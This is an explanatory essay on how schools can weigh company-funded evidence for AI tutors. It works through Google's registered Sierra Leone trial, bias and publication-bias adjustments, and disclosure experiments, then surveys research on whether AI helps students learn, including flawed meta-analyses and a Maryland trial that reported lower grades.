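A preregistered plan also doesn't ensure that the trial's setting resembles the buyer's. Each school had a field monitor for the whole trial, who charged the devices and fixed technical problems. A school district that buys licences for 4,000 pupils will not usually get a monitor. Without that support, pupils may use the product very little, as Stanford researchers found when they tested reading tutors.

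Companies can also place a registered trial beside weaker evidence. In the post that announced the Sierra Leone result, Google described a second "impact study", in Italian schools, where teachers found that 80 to 99% of pupils in each class had mastered the planned skills. Google mentions no comparison group, so readers can't tell how many pupils would have mastered them anyway. They may well trust the Italian figure more than they should because it appears beside a careful trial.

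Registration does make unfinished or unpublished trials easier to notice. Valdes Aspillaga (2025) registered a sister trial of Guided Learning in maths at seven Indian schools, with 100 classes and about 4,150 pupils, more than twice as many pupils as in Sierra Leone. Lessons were due to end on 20 February 2026, but on 28 January Google's *Powering India's Next Generation with the Science of Learning* (2026) already cited the trial under the heading "Proof from the classroom". It reported an early analysis of pupils' chats, in which nearly three in four conversations were aimed at understanding, but gave no test scores. The same month, according to City Montessori School's *AI Liearning Forum*, the school network's manager presented findings from the trial at a forum organised by Google India.

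By October 2026, the Indian maths trial's registry entry still listed no results. The delay may be innocent, since large trials often take a year or more to write up and Google has promised to publish the series. But a reader who has only the Sierra Leone result should remember that a larger trial of the same product exists. Nobody yet knows how common such gaps are across economics. *BITSS AM 2026 slides* (2026) describes ongoing work that uses the AEA registry to measure what share of the questions in trials' original designs never get a published answer.

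A company leaves no such trace if it never registers a trial, and a poor one if it registers late. The AEA RCT Registry lists 13 April 2026 as the start date of Fab AI's next Indian trial, in science, but the team registered it only on 20 August, though the start date may refer to preparation rather than lessons. The trial's plan, by Valdés Aspillaga, Khawar and Roman, improves on both Sierra Leone plans by including an estimate for pupils who receive the intended amount of Gemini and a comparison of pupils by their earlier achievement.

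## How large should the discount be?

A reader who has checked Google's Sierra Leone trial against its plans still has to decide how much of the reported gain to believe. Statisticians start from a simple equation:

reported effect = true effect + bias + chance error

Chance error shrinks as a study grows, but bias can be just as large in a study of a million pupils as in a small one. Bias is anything in how researchers ran or reported a study that pushes its result in one direction, such as dropping weak pupils from one group. Nobody knows the exact size of a study's bias, but a reader can make a best guess and say how unsure they are of it.

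The reader subtracts the expected bias from the reported effect, then adds the uncertainty about the bias to the uncertainty from chance. Finally, the reader combines the result with a prior, which is what they believed about such products before seeing the trial, and gives more weight to whichever is more precise.

The trial reported an effect of 0.258 SD, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 0.118. Suppose the reader's prior for the effect is 0.10 SD, give or take 0.15, and the reader expects bias to have inflated the result by 0.05, give or take 0.05, where each "give or take" is one standard deviation. Subtracting the expected bias leaves 0.208. Independent uncertainties add as squares, so the uncertainty in the corrected result is √(0.118² + 0.05²) = 0.128. The trial's weight is 0.15² / (0.15² + 0.128²) = 0.58, which leaves 0.42 for the prior. The discounted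 estimate is 0.58 × 0.208 + 0.42 × 0.10, or about 0.16 SD.

| Expected bias | Trial result after allowing for bias | Best estimate, with the prior | Chance that the true effect is above 0.125 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.258 ± 0.118 | 0.20 | 78% |
| 0.05 ± 0.05 | 0.208 ± 0.128 | 0.16 | 65% |
| 0.10 ± 0.10 | 0.158 ± 0.155 | 0.13 | 51% |

The last column uses the threshold of the imaginary school district, which needs a gain of 10 points on its reading test, or 0.125 SD, for a tutor to be worth the price. A tutor with this result seems fairly likely to meet that threshold if there is no bias, but the chance falls to about even with the largest bias in the table.

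The first row's estimate drops from 0.258 to 0.20 because a surprisingly good result from 48 classes is probably partly due to luck. The same result from a university's trial of the same size would drop as much. Only the further drop to 0.16 or 0.13 is due to Google's commercial stake.

All these inputs are judgements, including the prior. A reader who expected no effect beforehand, instead of 0.10 SD, would get 0.12 in the second row instead of 0.16. A prior based on published studies may also be too high, since many of those studies have the same biases.

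The third row, which assumes a bias of about 0.10, seems too harsh for this trial. It treats the trial like an average developer's study. Developers' studies in education report effects about 1.7 times as large as independent ones, and dividing 0.258 by 1.7 gives 0.15, a reduction of about 0.10. But this trial's outside testing, preregistered main analysis and inclusion of light users remove several of the likely reasons developers report larger effects.

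Assuming no bias seems too generous, though, because missing pupils could have raised the estimate by up to about 0.07 SD, the unadjusted estimate was 0.04 lower, and outsiders can't check the data. The second row is a reasonable compromise, because it puts both zero bias and the average developer's bias one standard deviation from the best guess. One could defend an expected bias of 0.03 or 0.08, but that would only move the final estimate to about 0.17 or 0.15.

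### Where the bias figures come from

Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, set out this approach for medical reviews. (Rebecca Turner, the first author, is not the Turner who studied antidepressant trials.) They first write down the question a decision-maker needs answered, then describe an ideal, flawless version of each study. Differences between the real study and its ideal version are sources of internal bias, while differences between the ideal version and the question are sources of external bias.

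In the Sierra Leone trial, missing pupils are a source of internal bias, and the field monitor in each school is a source of external bias for a district that won't have one. The same would be true of the monitors if a charity had run the trial. A district without monitors might therefore prefer the third row, but for reasons that have little to do with Google's honesty.

Several assessors then judge each source of bias separately. They ask what result that bias alone could produce if the treatment did nothing, and mark a range they think is twice as likely to contain the answer as not. They should not base these judgements on the study's own result. A reader who raises the expected bias because 0.258 looks suspiciously large counts the same doubt twice, since the prior already discounts surprising results.

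Turner and colleagues tried the method on eight studies of an injection that stops some pregnant women from developing antibodies dangerous to later babies. One Swedish study, which compared treated women partly with women from earlier years, had an odds ratio of 0.24 (1 would mean no effect), with an interval from 0.05 to 1.10. After the assessors allowed for biases unrelated to the size of the treatment's effect, the ratio rose to 0.39 and the interval widened to between 0.05 and 3.04.

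For all eight studies combined, however, adjusting for every bias mainly reduced confidence in the estimate. The odds ratio went from 0.28 to 0.25, which made the treatment look slightly better, but the variance of the estimate almost tripled. The largest study lost the most precision, as its standard error almost doubled. Similarly, if the maker of an AI tutor has data on 40,000 pupils but readers are unsure about the bias by 0.10 SD, adding more pupils can't bring their total uncertainty below 0.10 SD.

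The method's weak point is the assessors, who in this example were Turner and colleagues themselves. Welton and colleagues (2009) proposed estimating bias from large collections of earlier meta-analyses instead. Rhodes, Turner and colleagues set out to combine the two approaches in *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta-analysis*, so that assessors could start from measured averages of bias and adjust them for each trial. Such averages are mostly missing for AI products.

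### The trials a reader never sees

Turner and colleagues leave out publication bias and say that reviewers should deal with it first. A company that publishes only its best trial can mislead readers even if that trial has no flaws.

Suppose a company runs five trials like the one in Sierra Leone, each with a standard error of 0.118 SD, on a product that does nothing. The results will vary by chance around zero, and if they follow a bell curve, the best of the five will on average be 1.16 standard errors above zero, or about 0.14 SD. If the company publishes only that trial, the product will appear to have an effect of that size. The expected figure is 0.07 SD with two trials, 0.18 with ten and 0.22 with twenty. If the product's true effect were 0.10 SD, the best of five trials would show about 0.24 SD on average, close to what Google reported.

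Hidden trials can therefore matter more than the quality of the visible one. If a reader learned that the 0.258 was the best of five flawless trials, the best estimate would fall from 0.20 to about 0.12. Treating a single trial as an average developer's study lowered it slightly less, to 0.13. Independent tests and blind marking don't protect against this, because all five trials could have had them. Larger trials would help, since four times as many classes in each would halve the standard error, and the best of five would then exaggerate the effect by only 0.07.

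Nothing suggests that Google ran four other trials in Sierra Leone and hid them. But a reader of a typical company's brochure can't tell whether the company ran one trial or thirty.

### When silence is bad news

The economist Paul Milgrom (1981) showed that buyers can sometimes work out what a seller is hiding. Suppose five companies each have a trial of their AI tutor, with results of 0, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 SD. Buyers know that every company has a result, and nobody can fake one. If all five keep quiet, buyers assume the average of 0.20 for each, so the companies with 0.30 and 0.40 do better by publishing. Once they publish, buyers assume that the silent companies average 0.10, so the one with 0.20 publishes too. The average of the last two is 0.05, so the company with 0.10 also publishes. Only the company with a result of zero stays silent, and buyers can infer its result.

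This reasoning fails if buyers don't know whether a trial exists. Suppose five more companies have never run a trial, and their products also average 0.20 SD. If the companies with results of 0 and 0.10 don't publish, buyers can't distinguish them from these five. Buyers should then assume that the seven products average about 0.16, which is better than either company's actual result. A registry makes hiding harder because buyers can see which companies have a trial. If Google's larger trial in India stays unpublished for years, readers should count that against the product.

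Buyers can also infer less from a company's silence when publishing is difficult for honest reasons, such as the need to protect children's records, or when other buyers don't penalise silence. Few American schools seem to ask for evidence, so a company loses few sales by staying silent and may not bother to publish even a good result.

Milgrom's argument concerns results that a buyer can verify, but much of what companies tell buyers is closer to what economists call cheap talk, statements that take no money or effort to make and that nobody can check. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982) modelled an informed sender who advises a receiver with different interests. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's dissertation on disclosure, summarises their finding that the receiver uses the advice more when the two parties' interests are closer.

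To see how much a sales pitch can convey in such a model, suppose a tutor's true effect is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.40 SD, and the district will spend in proportion to the effect it expects. The company knows the true effect and wants the district to believe a figure 0.05 SD higher, but no higher than that, because disappointed customers cancel. If the company announced exact figures, it would add 0.05. A district that knew this would subtract 0.05, so the company would add more, and the figures would soon be meaningless.

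Two vague words can still convey some information. Suppose the company calls its product "modest" if the effect is below 0.10 and "good" if it is above. The district takes "modest" to mean 0.05 on average and "good" to mean 0.25. If the effect is exactly 0.10, the company would like the district to believe 0.15, halfway between those two averages. It therefore prefers "modest" for effects below 0.10 and "good" for effects above, and has no reason to lie. But if the company wanted to exaggerate by 0.10 or more, even these two words would carry no information. Most AI companies probably want buyers to expect as much as possible, at least until the contract is signed. In that case, a district should ignore the adjectives and ask for results it can check.

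### How much do readers discount in practice?

Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave American doctors summaries of trials of three invented drugs, and varied each trial's quality and funder. According to Scientific American's *Can the Source of Funding for Medical Research Affect the Results?*, 269 doctors responded. Some summaries named no funder, some named the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and others named a drug company that also employed the lead author as a consultant.

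The doctors paid most attention to a trial's quality. Their odds of giving a higher score for willingness to prescribe were nearly five times as great after a strong trial as after a weak one. The funder also mattered. Science-Based Medicine's *News flash doctors aren't all compliant pharma drones* gives an odds ratio of 0.68 for willingness to prescribe after a company-funded trial, compared with one that named no funder. At that ratio, if half the doctors would prescribe a drug when no funder was named, about 40% would when a company had paid for the trial. The odds after a company-funded trial were only about half those after an NIH-funded one.

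Kesselheim and colleagues worried that this discount could keep good treatments from patients. Jeffrey Drazen, then editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, argued in an editorial that doctors should judge a trial by its design, data and reporting, whoever paid for it. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on the journal's own blog, replied that many of a trial's design decisions don't fit into a summary, or even into an eight-page article. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* argued more cautiously that doctors are right to discount company research if hidden problems are more common in it, but that nobody knows precisely how large the discount should be.

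The blog's reply is stronger than Drazen's argument, because the evidence from drug trials shows that sponsored studies can pass the usual checks and still mislead. But the experiment can't show whether the doctors' discount was the right size, because it measured their willingness to prescribe, not how large they thought the benefit was. Company funding and the author's consultancy also always appeared together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

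Other doctors hardly discounted at all. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) showed each of 354 French general practitioners one of 75 real summaries of company-funded trials. Compared with a summary that had no disclosure, the doctors' confidence was 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale when the funder was named (interval −0.6 to 1.0), and 0.4 points lower when the authors' conflicts of interest were added. Both differences could be due to chance. The study was designed to detect only large differences, so it doesn't rule out a small discount.

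For *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) asked 395 Dutch psychiatrists directly whether drug companies can influence results. The psychiatrists strongly agreed, averaging 8 out of 10. Yet they rated an invented trial almost equally credible whether or not a company had funded it (4.64 and 4.76 out of 10). They rated a favourable result 0.81 points less credible than an unfavourable one, so they seem to have allowed for publication bias in general but not for the sponsor.

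The results may conflict because each American doctor saw three summaries with different funding statements, which drew attention to the difference, while the French and Dutch doctors each saw only one. A school board that reads a single company's brochure is in the same position as the French and Dutch doctors. It may know that companies exaggerate but not apply that knowledge to the brochure.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

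Disclosure can also change what the person with the stake says. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this with 147 students and six jars of coins, and Cain's dissertation gives the full results. Some students estimated the value of the jars after a ten-second look from about a metre away, and earned more for accurate estimates. The others could examine the jars closely and gave the estimators written advice. In one group, advisers earned more if the estimates were accurate. In two others, advisers earned more if the estimates were too high, and the estimators knew this in only one of those two groups.

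The jars were worth $18.16 on average. Advisers with no conflict suggested $16.48, those with a secret conflict $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict $24.16. Estimators who knew about the conflict moved further from the advice, by about $2.50 more than those who didn't, but the advice had risen by $4. Their average error grew from $5.14 to $6.69.

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may expect listeners to discount what they hear, and exaggerate to make up for it. They may also feel that misleading someone is fairer once that person "has been warned".

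The jars were an imperfect test because students tended to underestimate their value, so some exaggeration brought the advice closer to the truth. Cain's second experiment, with 261 people and the prices of real houses, avoided most of this problem. Advisers without a conflict of interest suggested about $204,000 on average. Those with one suggested about $236,000 if it was secret and $255,000 if it was disclosed.

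Later results are mixed. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure can make advice less biased when advisers believe their profession puts clients first. Sah also repeated the house-price experiment and again found more biased advice after disclosure. She found little or no sign that listeners discounted the advice more. In the combined data from both experiments, listeners earned less with disclosure than without it.

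Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that the experiments that support disclosure make lying unrealistically obvious. In some, advisers knew the range in which the true value lay and gave figures outside it, so listeners could catch them. Real-world bias is often unintentional and hard to prove. The criticism is fair, though Cain is also defending his own earlier finding.

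The advisers in these experiments could give any number they liked. Researchers who have registered their main analysis have much less room to exaggerate, so disclosure is more likely to backfire in a sales meeting than in a trial report. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) also found that people trusted advice less after a disclosure but could feel more obliged to follow it. Cain and Banker add that this pressure falls when people can reject the advice out of the adviser's sight, so a school board should probably not vote while the salesperson is in the room.

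### The case against a fixed percentage

A district with no statistician might prefer a simple rule, such as taking 40% off every company's figure. Measured averages give this some support. The cut would be about 41% based on the developer effect, roughly 30% based on Oostrom's comparisons of the same drugs, and about a quarter based on the gap between the journals' and the regulator's results for antidepressants. A fixed rule also stops readers from discounting only the companies they dislike, and it would be better than not discounting at all.

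But a percentage cut doesn't properly correct some kinds of bias. The best of five trials of a useless product shows an effect of about 0.14 SD, and cutting that by 41% still leaves 0.08 when the true effect is zero. The result also depends on the starting figure. Google's 0.258 and the 0.380 on its product page come from the same trial, but a 41% cut reduces the first to 0.15 and the second to 0.22. If companies knew that every buyer applied the same cut, they would have a reason to advertise the larger figure, much as the advisers in Cain's study raised their estimates.

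A uniform cut also removes part of a company's reason to run a better trial. The imaginary tutor's gain of 12 points would shrink to 7, below the 10 that the district needs, whether the company used its own vocabulary test or the state exam. And a percentage cut lowers the estimate without showing how uncertain it is.

A measured average works better as a starting point. If a district knows only that the developer of a reading or maths product ran the study, a cut of about 40% is defensible. The cut should be smaller if there was outside testing, a registered analysis or a full count of pupils, and larger if data are missing or trials went unreported. For AI in hospitals and workplaces, even the starting point is a guess. Dunn's *Can Data and A.I. Make it Easier to Manage the Impacts* proposes public datasets on funding, conflicts of interest and bias, which researchers could use to estimate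 such adjustments.

The district should write down its figure and its reasons, so that the company can answer them. If Google released anonymised scores and its code, and these showed that the missing pupils and the choice of analysis had made no difference, a reader using the second row of the table could raise their figure most of the way from 0.16 to 0.20.

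## How good is the evidence that AI helps students learn?

Anyone who discounts a company's study needs an independent estimate of how well such products usually work. There is plenty of published research on AI in education, but little of it can supply that estimate. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (kindergarten to age 18), by Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), reviewed 818 papers that Stanford's SCALE Initiative had collected by October 2025. Only 20 had strong evidence of cause and effect, and none of those tested AI on students in American schools. Most of the other papers described how people use AI or tested the software itself.

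By the November 2026 update, the collection had doubled to 1,686 papers, and Walker and colleagues counted 52 strong ones. Five of the new ones studied AI use by students in American schools, and a sixth tested a tool for teachers there. Most papers in the collection are preprints, which journals haven't yet reviewed. A Google model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, did much of the first sorting. At least two researchers checked each paper in the final set, but they may never have seen good studies that the model excluded.

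### With the AI and without it

Students usually do better work while they have an AI tool. Fesler and colleagues list such gains in American college students' maths proofs, Turkish pupils' practice problems and German pupils' English essays. But a calculator also helps pupils get more sums right, and schools want to know what their pupils can do without the tool. Results on later tests without AI were mixed.

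Bastani and colleagues (2025) found the clearest harm. About 1,000 high-school students in Türkiye practised maths in four 90-minute sessions. Some used a plain GPT-4 chatbot, some used a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and the rest worked from their textbook. Students with the plain chatbot did better than the textbook group in practice but scored 17% lower on an exam without AI. Students with the hints did about as well on the exam as the textbook group, so the hints prevented the harm but didn't produce a gain.

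American undergraduates, by contrast, learned more with an ordinary chatbot in the 211-person trial by Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Those allowed AI still had a lead of 0.21 SD on a test without it a week later. (Straight afterwards, on a test with five questions, the lead was 7.2 percentage points, or about a third of a question per student.)

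A chatbot may have hurt in one trial and helped in the other because, as Walker and colleagues suggest, the effect depends on whether students use AI to understand the material or to produce the work for them. This explanation is plausible and fits several studies, but the direct evidence for it is thin. Contractor and Reyes found that the advantage faded for students who had AI write for them, but they classified only 9% of AI users that way. About 105 students were allowed AI and 70% of them used it, so the group was roughly seven people, all of whom had chosen for themselves how to use it.

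Contractor and Reyes point out that studies also differ in how much time students spend. In their trial, both groups had the same 35 minutes. In a trial with 85 Brazilian business students, those using ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours preparing a presentation, while the others spent 5.8 hours. The ChatGPT group did worse on a surprise test 45 days later. AI may have harmed their understanding, or they may have done worse because they studied for about half as long. A company could truthfully report the first kind of trial as a learning gain and the second as a time saving. Time doesn't explain the Turkish result, however, because all of those students practised in sessions of the same length.

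It is also not settled whether tutors should hold back the answer. In a trial with 199 American college students, those who got the answer and an explanation immediately did better afterwards than those whose chatbot began with encouragement and hints. A company that advertises that its tutor "never gives the answer" is therefore describing a design choice that has helped in some trials and not in others.

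Walker and colleagues' tables give details of the five new studies of AI use by American school students:

| What researchers tested | Design and size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An AI tutor added to a maths practice platform | Randomised, 6,997 pupils in 20 schools | Slower practice, no overall gain on a later test |
| Learn Your Way, an interactive AI textbook | Randomised, 58 students | Higher scores than with a digital textbook, at once and 3 to 7 days later |
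| Coursemojo, an AI reading and writing tool, in Tennessee | Quasi-experiment, 2,045 pupils | About 8 points higher on the state test |
| Coursemojo in Texas | Quasi-experiment, 2,771 pupils | 10.5 points higher on the state test, no clear difference on a second test |
| The arrival of ChatGPT among users of ALEKS, a maths platform | Quasi-experiment, 3.2 million interactions, including college students | Worse results on supervised questions of the kind that are easy to paste into a chatbot |

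The only large randomised trial of the five found no overall gain. The favourable results come from a very small trial and two comparisons without random assignment. A strength of the Coursemojo studies is that they used state tests the company didn't write, but schools that take up a new reading tool may differ from their neighbours in ways nobody measured. The Texas result also shows how much a headline can depend on the choice of test, even when both tests are independent of the product.

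### Who was behind these studies?

At least two of the 52 papers list Google as an author, but the published tables leave out funders, so readers can't use them to count the company-funded papers. Others test a named product, such as Coursemojo, ALEKS, the well-being app Flourish or TeachFX, which gives teachers feedback on their lessons. LXD Research, a research firm, published both Coursemojo studies. Someone could find out who paid for the research by reading the funding and affiliation statements in all 52 papers, which would take a few days. It is odd that a review meant for school leaders leaves this information out.

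One of Google's two papers covers the trial in Sierra Leone. The other covers an exploratory trial with Eedi, which runs a maths platform, in five British secondary schools. For seven weeks, 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 got help through a chat window, some from human tutors and others from LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching. The trial also included hints written in advance. Pupils with LearnLM did at least as well as those with human tutors, and better when they moved on to new topics.

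The result is encouraging, but it supports a narrower claim than "AI can replace a tutor". An expert tutor reviewed every message from LearnLM before the pupil saw it, so the trial tested a tutor working with AI drafts. It did not test an unsupervised chatbot, which is cheaper for a school to buy. The sample was also small, and Google and Eedi both had an interest in the result. The tutor's review and the small sample would be reasons for caution whoever had published the trial.

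Researchers without company backing can also have a stake. Susanna Loeb is an author of both Stanford reviews and of a trial of Tutor CoPilot, a tool that suggests replies to human tutors as they teach. The reviews count Tutor CoPilot among the more promising tools. This overlap is worth noticing, as it would be if a Google employee reviewed a Google study, but it is no reason to reject the reviews, since at least two people assessed each paper and the trial was large.

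### Thirty-nine favourable reviews

Stanford's reviewers kept about 3 papers in every 100, but other academics have been far less strict. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports that all 39 meta-analyses of AI in education found substantial benefits. Patrick O'Neill, a professor at a community college in Indiana, audited 14 of them, which have more than 3,000 citations. He found impossible statistics, invented references and many underlying studies that could not show whether AI had helped anyone learn. In one of those studies, nursing students who spent three hours a week with an instructor using AI did better than students who had no study sessions.

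O'Neill also found that, in two-thirds of their calls for papers on the subject, journals asked specifically for research on AI's benefits. A researcher whose trial showed no benefit would reasonably conclude that such a journal didn't want it. This can bias the literature even if no company is involved, much as drug journals ended up with too few failed trials.

An audit of 14 papers can't prove that the other 25 are bad, although Justin Reich, who studies education technology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says they are all flawed. O'Neill has since begun a new meta-analysis, limited to 44 well-designed experiments. According to Barshay, its results are much less favourable than the published ones.

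A larger analysis using different methods supports the same conclusion. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, František Bartoš and colleagues reanalyzed 1,840 individual results from 67 meta-analyses and found severe publication bias. Correcting for it cut the average effect from roughly 0.6 SD to 0.196 SD, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.323.

This correction is larger than any in the evidence on commercial stakes. Developers' studies of teaching programmes reported effects 1.7 times as large as independent studies did, while the uncorrected average here is about three times the corrected one. The two ratios measure different things, and corrections for publication bias are rough when results vary this much. Still, an uncorrected academic average probably needs a larger discount than the 40% a reader might take off a company's figure.

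Even the corrected average is little help in judging a particular product. Bartoš and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new study could lie anywhere from −1.5 to 1.9 SD, which is to say from great harm to great benefit. They looked for types of use that reliably helped and found none. Tipton, a meta-analysis specialist at Northwestern University quoted by Barshay, likens asking whether AI helps students learn to asking whether maths education works, which depends on how somebody teaches it.

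One of the most widely cited of these papers has been retracted. Wang and Fan (2025) combined 51 studies of ChatGPT and reported an effect on learning performance of 0.87 SD, larger than researchers have typically found for software built as a tutor. A Springer Nature journal published the paper in May 2025. After two Norwegian scholars complained, the journal retracted it on 22 April 2026 because discrepancies had reduced the editor's confidence in its analysis and conclusions. By then hundreds of other papers had cited it.

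In *Color Me Confounded*, Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) examined the studies in Wang and Fan's meta-analysis and in another by Deng and colleagues (2025), which reported an effect of 0.70 SD. Among the studies that only Wang and Fan had included, one was a duplicate, one had itself been retracted, one did not compare users with non-users, and one was a meta-analysis.

They mainly examined whether the comparisons were fair. Suppose one class solves problems with ChatGPT and another solves them with no help. If the first class learns more, the reason may be that it had help, and a textbook or a classmate might have worked just as well. Of the 63 comparisons from Deng and colleagues' meta-analysis, 11 used the same teaching methods for both groups. The methods differed in 19, and in 18 of those the difference favoured the ChatGPT group. For the other 33, the papers gave too little detail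 to judge.

Seven of the 48 comparisons that tested learning directly were also unfair in a more basic way, because they let the ChatGPT group use ChatGPT during the final test. Lawson and colleagues set these aside. ChatGPT users did better in 27 of the remaining 41, but Lawson and colleagues could confirm that the two groups had the same methods, practice and time in only one of those 27.

That last figure is harsh because it counts missing information as a failure. If every unclear paper is assumed to pass, 43 of the 63 comparisons do. The true number is presumably somewhere in between. But a buyer can't use a result without knowing what the comparison group was doing. The same problem can arise in much better studies. The World Bank's trial in Nigeria, for instance, tested teacher-guided sessions with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot in after-school English classes. Unless the comparison pupils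 also had a teacher and an extra class, any gain would be the combined effect of the teacher, the class and the chatbot.

*LLAMA LIMA*, a more careful synthesis, covers mathematics. Its first version, in January 2026, included only 15 studies from 932 records and found an average effect of 0.31 SD, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.58. The interval excludes zero but is wide because there was still so little evidence to combine.

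The critics blame these problems on haste, selective publication and weak peer review, not company money. In Code Acts in Education's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, Ben Williamson of the University of Edinburgh warns that if academic research is this unreliable, schools may turn to technology companies as their main source of trusted evidence. Even after a discount for Google's stake, its registered trial in Sierra Leone is better evidence than most of the studies in the 39 meta-analyses, largely because those studies are so weak.

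### A bad result needs checking too

Readers who have learned to distrust reports of AI's benefits may accept reports of its harms too easily. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, October 2026) reported that an AI study assistant had lowered university students' grades by 0.37 standard deviations. This is a large loss, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile.

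The University of Maryland built the assistant on GPT-4o, and it drew on course materials that instructors selected. Barshay (2026) explains in *Same researcher, opposite results* that the provost, Jennifer King Rice, asked for the study before giving the tool to all 40,000 students. Rice also co-wrote the study. By the definition used for teaching programmes, this was a developer's study, and the university deserves credit for publishing an unfavourable result.

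The design was strong in several ways. Liu and colleagues grouped 30 instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose half of them to offer the assistant in autumn 2025. The courses had 2,379 students. Overall, grades were 0.27 SD lower where the assistant was available. The figure of 0.37 comes from instructors who taught exactly the same course. Students with access also took part 0.90 SD less in online course activities, and the estimated loss in grades was larger for those whose parents had not been to university.

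But few students used the tool. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students who had access ever opened it, and about 40% of those used it for only one session. Only two instructors ended the term with it set to guide students towards an answer. The others left it in the mode that simply gives the answer, so it did little tutoring.

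The calculation that turned Google's 0.258 SD into 0.380 gives implausible results here. If the assistant harmed only the students who used it, the whole average loss of 0.27 SD must come from that 15%, who would have lost 0.27 / 0.15 = 1.8 SD each. That would take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 4%, in many cases after one session. Participation would have fallen by about 6 SD per user.

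So the harm, if it is real, must have reached students who never opened the assistant. Liu and colleagues say that readers should take the wider availability of AI into account, and students may, for example, have taken an official tool as a sign that AI was welcome in the course and turned to ChatGPT. Or the two groups of instructors may have differed, since random assignment can't be relied on to even out differences with only 15 instructors in each group. A few strict markers could shift a group's average noticeably, and students whose instructor sets fewer online quizzes will seem to participate less.

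The trial is reasonable evidence that a university won't raise grades by switching on a chatbot and sending out instructions, but weak evidence that doing so lowers them by a third of a standard deviation. If a company had reported a gain of 0.37 SD from a product that 85% of students never opened, sceptics would have rejected the claim at once. They should judge this result by the same standard.

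Liu released a second study in the same month, with a more positive result but a weaker design. It followed 6,000 pupils in Arizona whose schools had Goblins, a maths website with an AI tutor. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on a state-wide year-end test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. A non-profit, Accelerate, commissioned the study, so readers need not suspect the seller of influencing it. But independent funding doesn't rule out the possibility that keen pupils solve more problems and would score higher even without the tutor. The same objection applies to SchoolAI's comparison of heavy and light users.

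### Old evidence for a new feature

Many schools will get AI as an addition to products they already own. *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials* (2026), from EdReports, a non-profit that reviews teaching materials, examined what ten providers of these materials say publicly about their AI products. The ten included four of the largest American publishers. The providers made confident claims about personal attention, saved time and engagement. They often supported these claims with research done on an established product before it had AI features. Evidence about the AI features themselves was much less common. EdReports looked only at public information, so a company may have better evidence that it hasn't released.

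Evidence from before a product added AI doesn't show whether the AI helps students learn. Suppose a good randomised trial of a maths program found a gain of 0.15 SD. Pupils in that trial worked through problems alone, got some wrong, and tried again. The company now adds a chatbot that explains each step on request. If pupils learned from the struggle, the chatbot may remove the part that worked. If they mostly got stuck and gave up, it may help a great deal. The old trial can't show which effect the chatbot will have, because nobody in it had the chatbot.

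The large American trial in the table tested almost exactly this. Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026) gave some pupils on a maths platform an added AI tutor with hints and explanations. Those pupils practised more slowly, finished fewer questions and, on the whole, learned no more than pupils without the tutor. But when the platform required three correct answers in a row before a pupil could move on, the tutor improved results on one of the skills practised, though not on the broader test. Even if the platform had excellent evidence behind it, a school would have been wrong to assume that the tutor made it better.

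A similar trial added AI summaries of pupils' progress to ASSISTments, a maths platform with good earlier evidence of learning gains. The 874 teachers in the trial saw either the standard reports or reports with the summaries. With the summaries, more pupils started and finished their assignments, but their scores didn't improve. A company could honestly advertise the rise in completed assignments, but it would mislead if it also cited the platform's earlier learning gains, which came before the summaries were added.

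Evidence can go out of date even when the product stays the same. The ALEKS study compared two kinds of maths problem before and after ChatGPT's release: text problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, and problems that depend on a graph, which are harder to paste. After the release, older students spent less time on the text problems when unsupervised. When supervised, their odds of answering text problems correctly fell by about 25% relative to the graph problems. The comparison was not randomised, but the pattern is hard to explain without chatbots. If chatbots are the cause, trials of homework software from before 2022 measured its effect on pupils who did the homework themselves, and a company that cites such a trial today may be overstating its product's benefit.

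### Which uses have support

The evidence is strongest for narrow uses in which a person still does most of the work. In Brazil, about 19,000 pupils in 178 schools took part in a year-long trial of essay-feedback software that predated ChatGPT. Those who got the automated feedback scored higher in a later exam, and adding human graders brought no further gain. In a trial with 900 tutors, Tutor CoPilot's suggestions raised the share of pupils who mastered a lesson's topic by 4 to 14 percentage points, and weaker tutors gained most. Google's trials in Sierra Leone and Britain also kept a teacher or tutor in charge.

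However, helping teachers doesn't guarantee that their pupils benefit. When 193 teachers in Türkiye received a general chatbot for planning and marking, they mostly used it to write materials, which they revised little. Their pupils lost some motivation and confidence. Average exam scores didn't change, but scores fell in the classes of weaker teachers, the reverse of what happened with Tutor CoPilot. In a trial at an American university, assistants who received AI suggestions gave nearly twice as much feedback on essays. Students revised those essays better but did no better on a later test.

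For students who study alone with a chatbot, the evidence supports little more than short-term gains under supervision. A few trials find that the gains last a week, but no trial in Stanford's collection yet shows whether they last longer. There is no good evidence that giving students a general chatbot will raise their grades, or that AI "improves learning" in general, which is what the 39 meta-analyses seemed to establish.

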